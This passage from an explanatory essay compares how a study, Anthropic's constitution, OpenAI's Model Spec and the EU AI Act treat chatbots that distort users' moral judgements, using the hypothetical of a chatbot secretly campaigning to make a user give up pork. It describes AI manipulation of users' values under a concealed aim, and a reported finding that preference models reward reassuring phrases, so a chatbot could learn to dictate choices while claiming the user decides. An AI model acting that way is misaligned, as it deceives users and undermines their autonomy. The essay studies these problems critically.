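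The signs of actual distortion include remarks such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said". Such a remark is a spontaneous version of Christman's test, under which a value is not a person's own if learning how she acquired it would alienate her from it. But Ruth can't react to an aim she never learns about. If the persuasion worked well enough, she would thank the chatbot for helping her think, and the classifier might record her response as thoughtful integration.

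Finding no distorted value judgements in the main sample is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Sharma and colleagues say much the same, comparing users whose judgements are distorted to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. They recommend interviewing users, following them across several conversations and running randomised trials. Interviews could include Christman's test if the interviewer first told users how the chatbot had influenced them.

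### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Developers also publish standards for how their models should treat users' judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. They want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". That wording fits choices about a user's own life better than moral questions such as Ruth's, which is about what she owes to pigs.

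The constitution's passages on honesty are more relevant to her. Under them, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage people to think independently rather than rely on it. One reason is that a chatbot that nudges everyone towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude is also supposed to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

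The disclosure test would catch the campaigning chatbot, because its instructions told it not to mention its aim. The test is less useful against a bias that nobody intended. If a model always put animal suffering first because of such a bias, the test would miss it, since there would be no hidden aim to disclose.

Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own and ranks them above helpfulness. Claude can hold these values and still respect Ruth's judgement, just as a teacher with strong convictions can run a fair debate. But Claude's values are involved as well as the user's, especially when Claude decides what to refuse.

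The constitution relies mostly on judgement rather than fixed rules, and Anthropic does not intend it as "a rigid legal document". This lets Anthropic allow for cases that a rule would handle badly, but outsiders will find it hard to say exactly when Claude has fallen short. For example, an answer that gives two-thirds of its space to one side may be biased, or there may be more to say for that side.

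### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

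These aims can conflict. To serve what Ruth really wants, rather than what she typed, the model has to predict it, and that prediction could then replace her decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec on this problem. Under that passage, the model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, for instance before she sends an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

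This is a good rule for value-based advisers too. Suppose GPT predicts that Ruth would give up meat if she knew more about farming. It may tell her what she has missed, but it shouldn't start planning vegetarian dinners as though she had agreed. Even if the prediction is accurate, she has taken no part in the decision.

OpenAI also says it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Lara objects to letting designers' values determine moral judgements for a similar reason. But OpenAI can't avoid that position entirely, since it still sets limits on the instructions users and developers can give.

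By default, GPT should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one just because it guesses the user would like to hear it. This rule is meant to prevent flattery. Ruth can still ask for the strongest case against eating meat, and she could then discount it because she knows she asked for one side.

A developer's request is different because Ruth may never see it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The company behind her meal-planning app could therefore ask GPT to argue for vegetarianism. GPT is supposed to be truthful about what it does, but Ruth would have to think to ask. OpenAI described the aim as "avoiding steering users with an agenda" when it released an earlier version of the Spec, and the developer's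 agenda matters as much for Ruth as the model's.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because few people would mind a reminder to wait. It is much harder to say how often GPT should mention pigs to someone who asks for a bacon recipe.

### Whether the models comply

According to Constantin, OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and promise that Anthropic will disclose any differences.

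The transcripts in which Claude confidently judged users' partners are evidence of such a shortfall. But they date from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show how well Claude follows it now.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training discourages such verdicts. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably in a trial run. They collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then selected the answers that a standard preference model scored highest. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the others, even though Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour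 helpful, honest and harmless answers. So a company that wants its chatbot to support independent judgement probably has to train it specifically to do so.

The model that graded these answers sometimes gave identical advice different grades because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers used a grader like this to train a chatbot, the chatbot might learn to tell Ruth exactly what to do and then assure her that the choice is hers.

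Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built an outside test, HumanAgencyBench, in 2025 to measure how well chatbots support users' agency. They found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. This suggests that a high average can hide a particular weakness. It is weaker evidence that Claude still has that weakness, because Anthropic has since replaced the models tested.

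### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Companies can rewrite their own standards, but they can't rewrite Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prohibits anyone from selling, deploying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

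1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to her, to another person or to a group.

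The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Under the guidelines, a system is banned only if it meets all four conditions. The relevant harms include physical, psychological and financial harm. Persuasion falls outside the ban when the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge for themselves.

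The second condition covers effects as well as aims, which partly avoids the problem of finding an intention in a language model. A company does not have to intend the harm either. The guidelines also allow that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it, even though the first condition includes the word "purposefully".

The campaigning chatbot could plausibly meet the first three conditions. It hid its aim and withheld facts about farms where pigs live well, which left Ruth poorly informed, and she gave up pork that she would otherwise have kept eating. She may miss the taste, and Easter lunch may be awkward, but a court would be unlikely to call either a significant harm.

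The ban could well apply if the same chatbot led a user with an eating disorder to stop eating properly, or talked someone into giving her life savings to an animal charity. The chatbot's method and its disregard for the user's own values would be the same in each case, and only the damage would differ.

There is a good reason for the harm condition, since without it officials could fine companies for one-sided arguments about meat, religion or abortion, and would have to decide which arguments were one-sided. But the condition also means that a company can obey Article 5(1)(a) and still fail to respect its users' autonomy. EU consumer law covers some less harmful manipulation, but it mainly protects people's decisions as customers, so it may not apply to a moral campaign that sells nothing.

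The table compares what each standard tests, with separate rows for how *Who's in Charge?* defines a distorted value judgement and how it measures the potential for one.

| Standard | Source | Participation | Concealment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition used by Sharma and colleagues** | Yes: the judgement must be true to the user's values | No: deference is acceptable if the judgement still fits her values | Only if it distorts her judgement | Not required |
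| **Their rating of potential** | No: her values are rarely visible | Yes: how far she delegates moral judgement | Barely: subtle influence can count as "mild" | Not required |
| **Anthropic's constitution** | Partly: users reach their own conclusions, but Claude also has values | Yes: independent thinking over reliance | Yes: influence should be fit to disclose | A separate concern |
| **OpenAI's Model Spec** | Partly: what matters to the user, within limits set by OpenAI and developers | Yes: GPT supports her reflection and leaves the decision to her | Partly: GPT should be truthful, but a developer can choose its perspective | A separate value |
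| **Article 5(1)(a)** | Indirectly: she would have decided otherwise | Partly: her ability to make an informed decision | Often, but open manipulation can also count | Required, and it must be significant |
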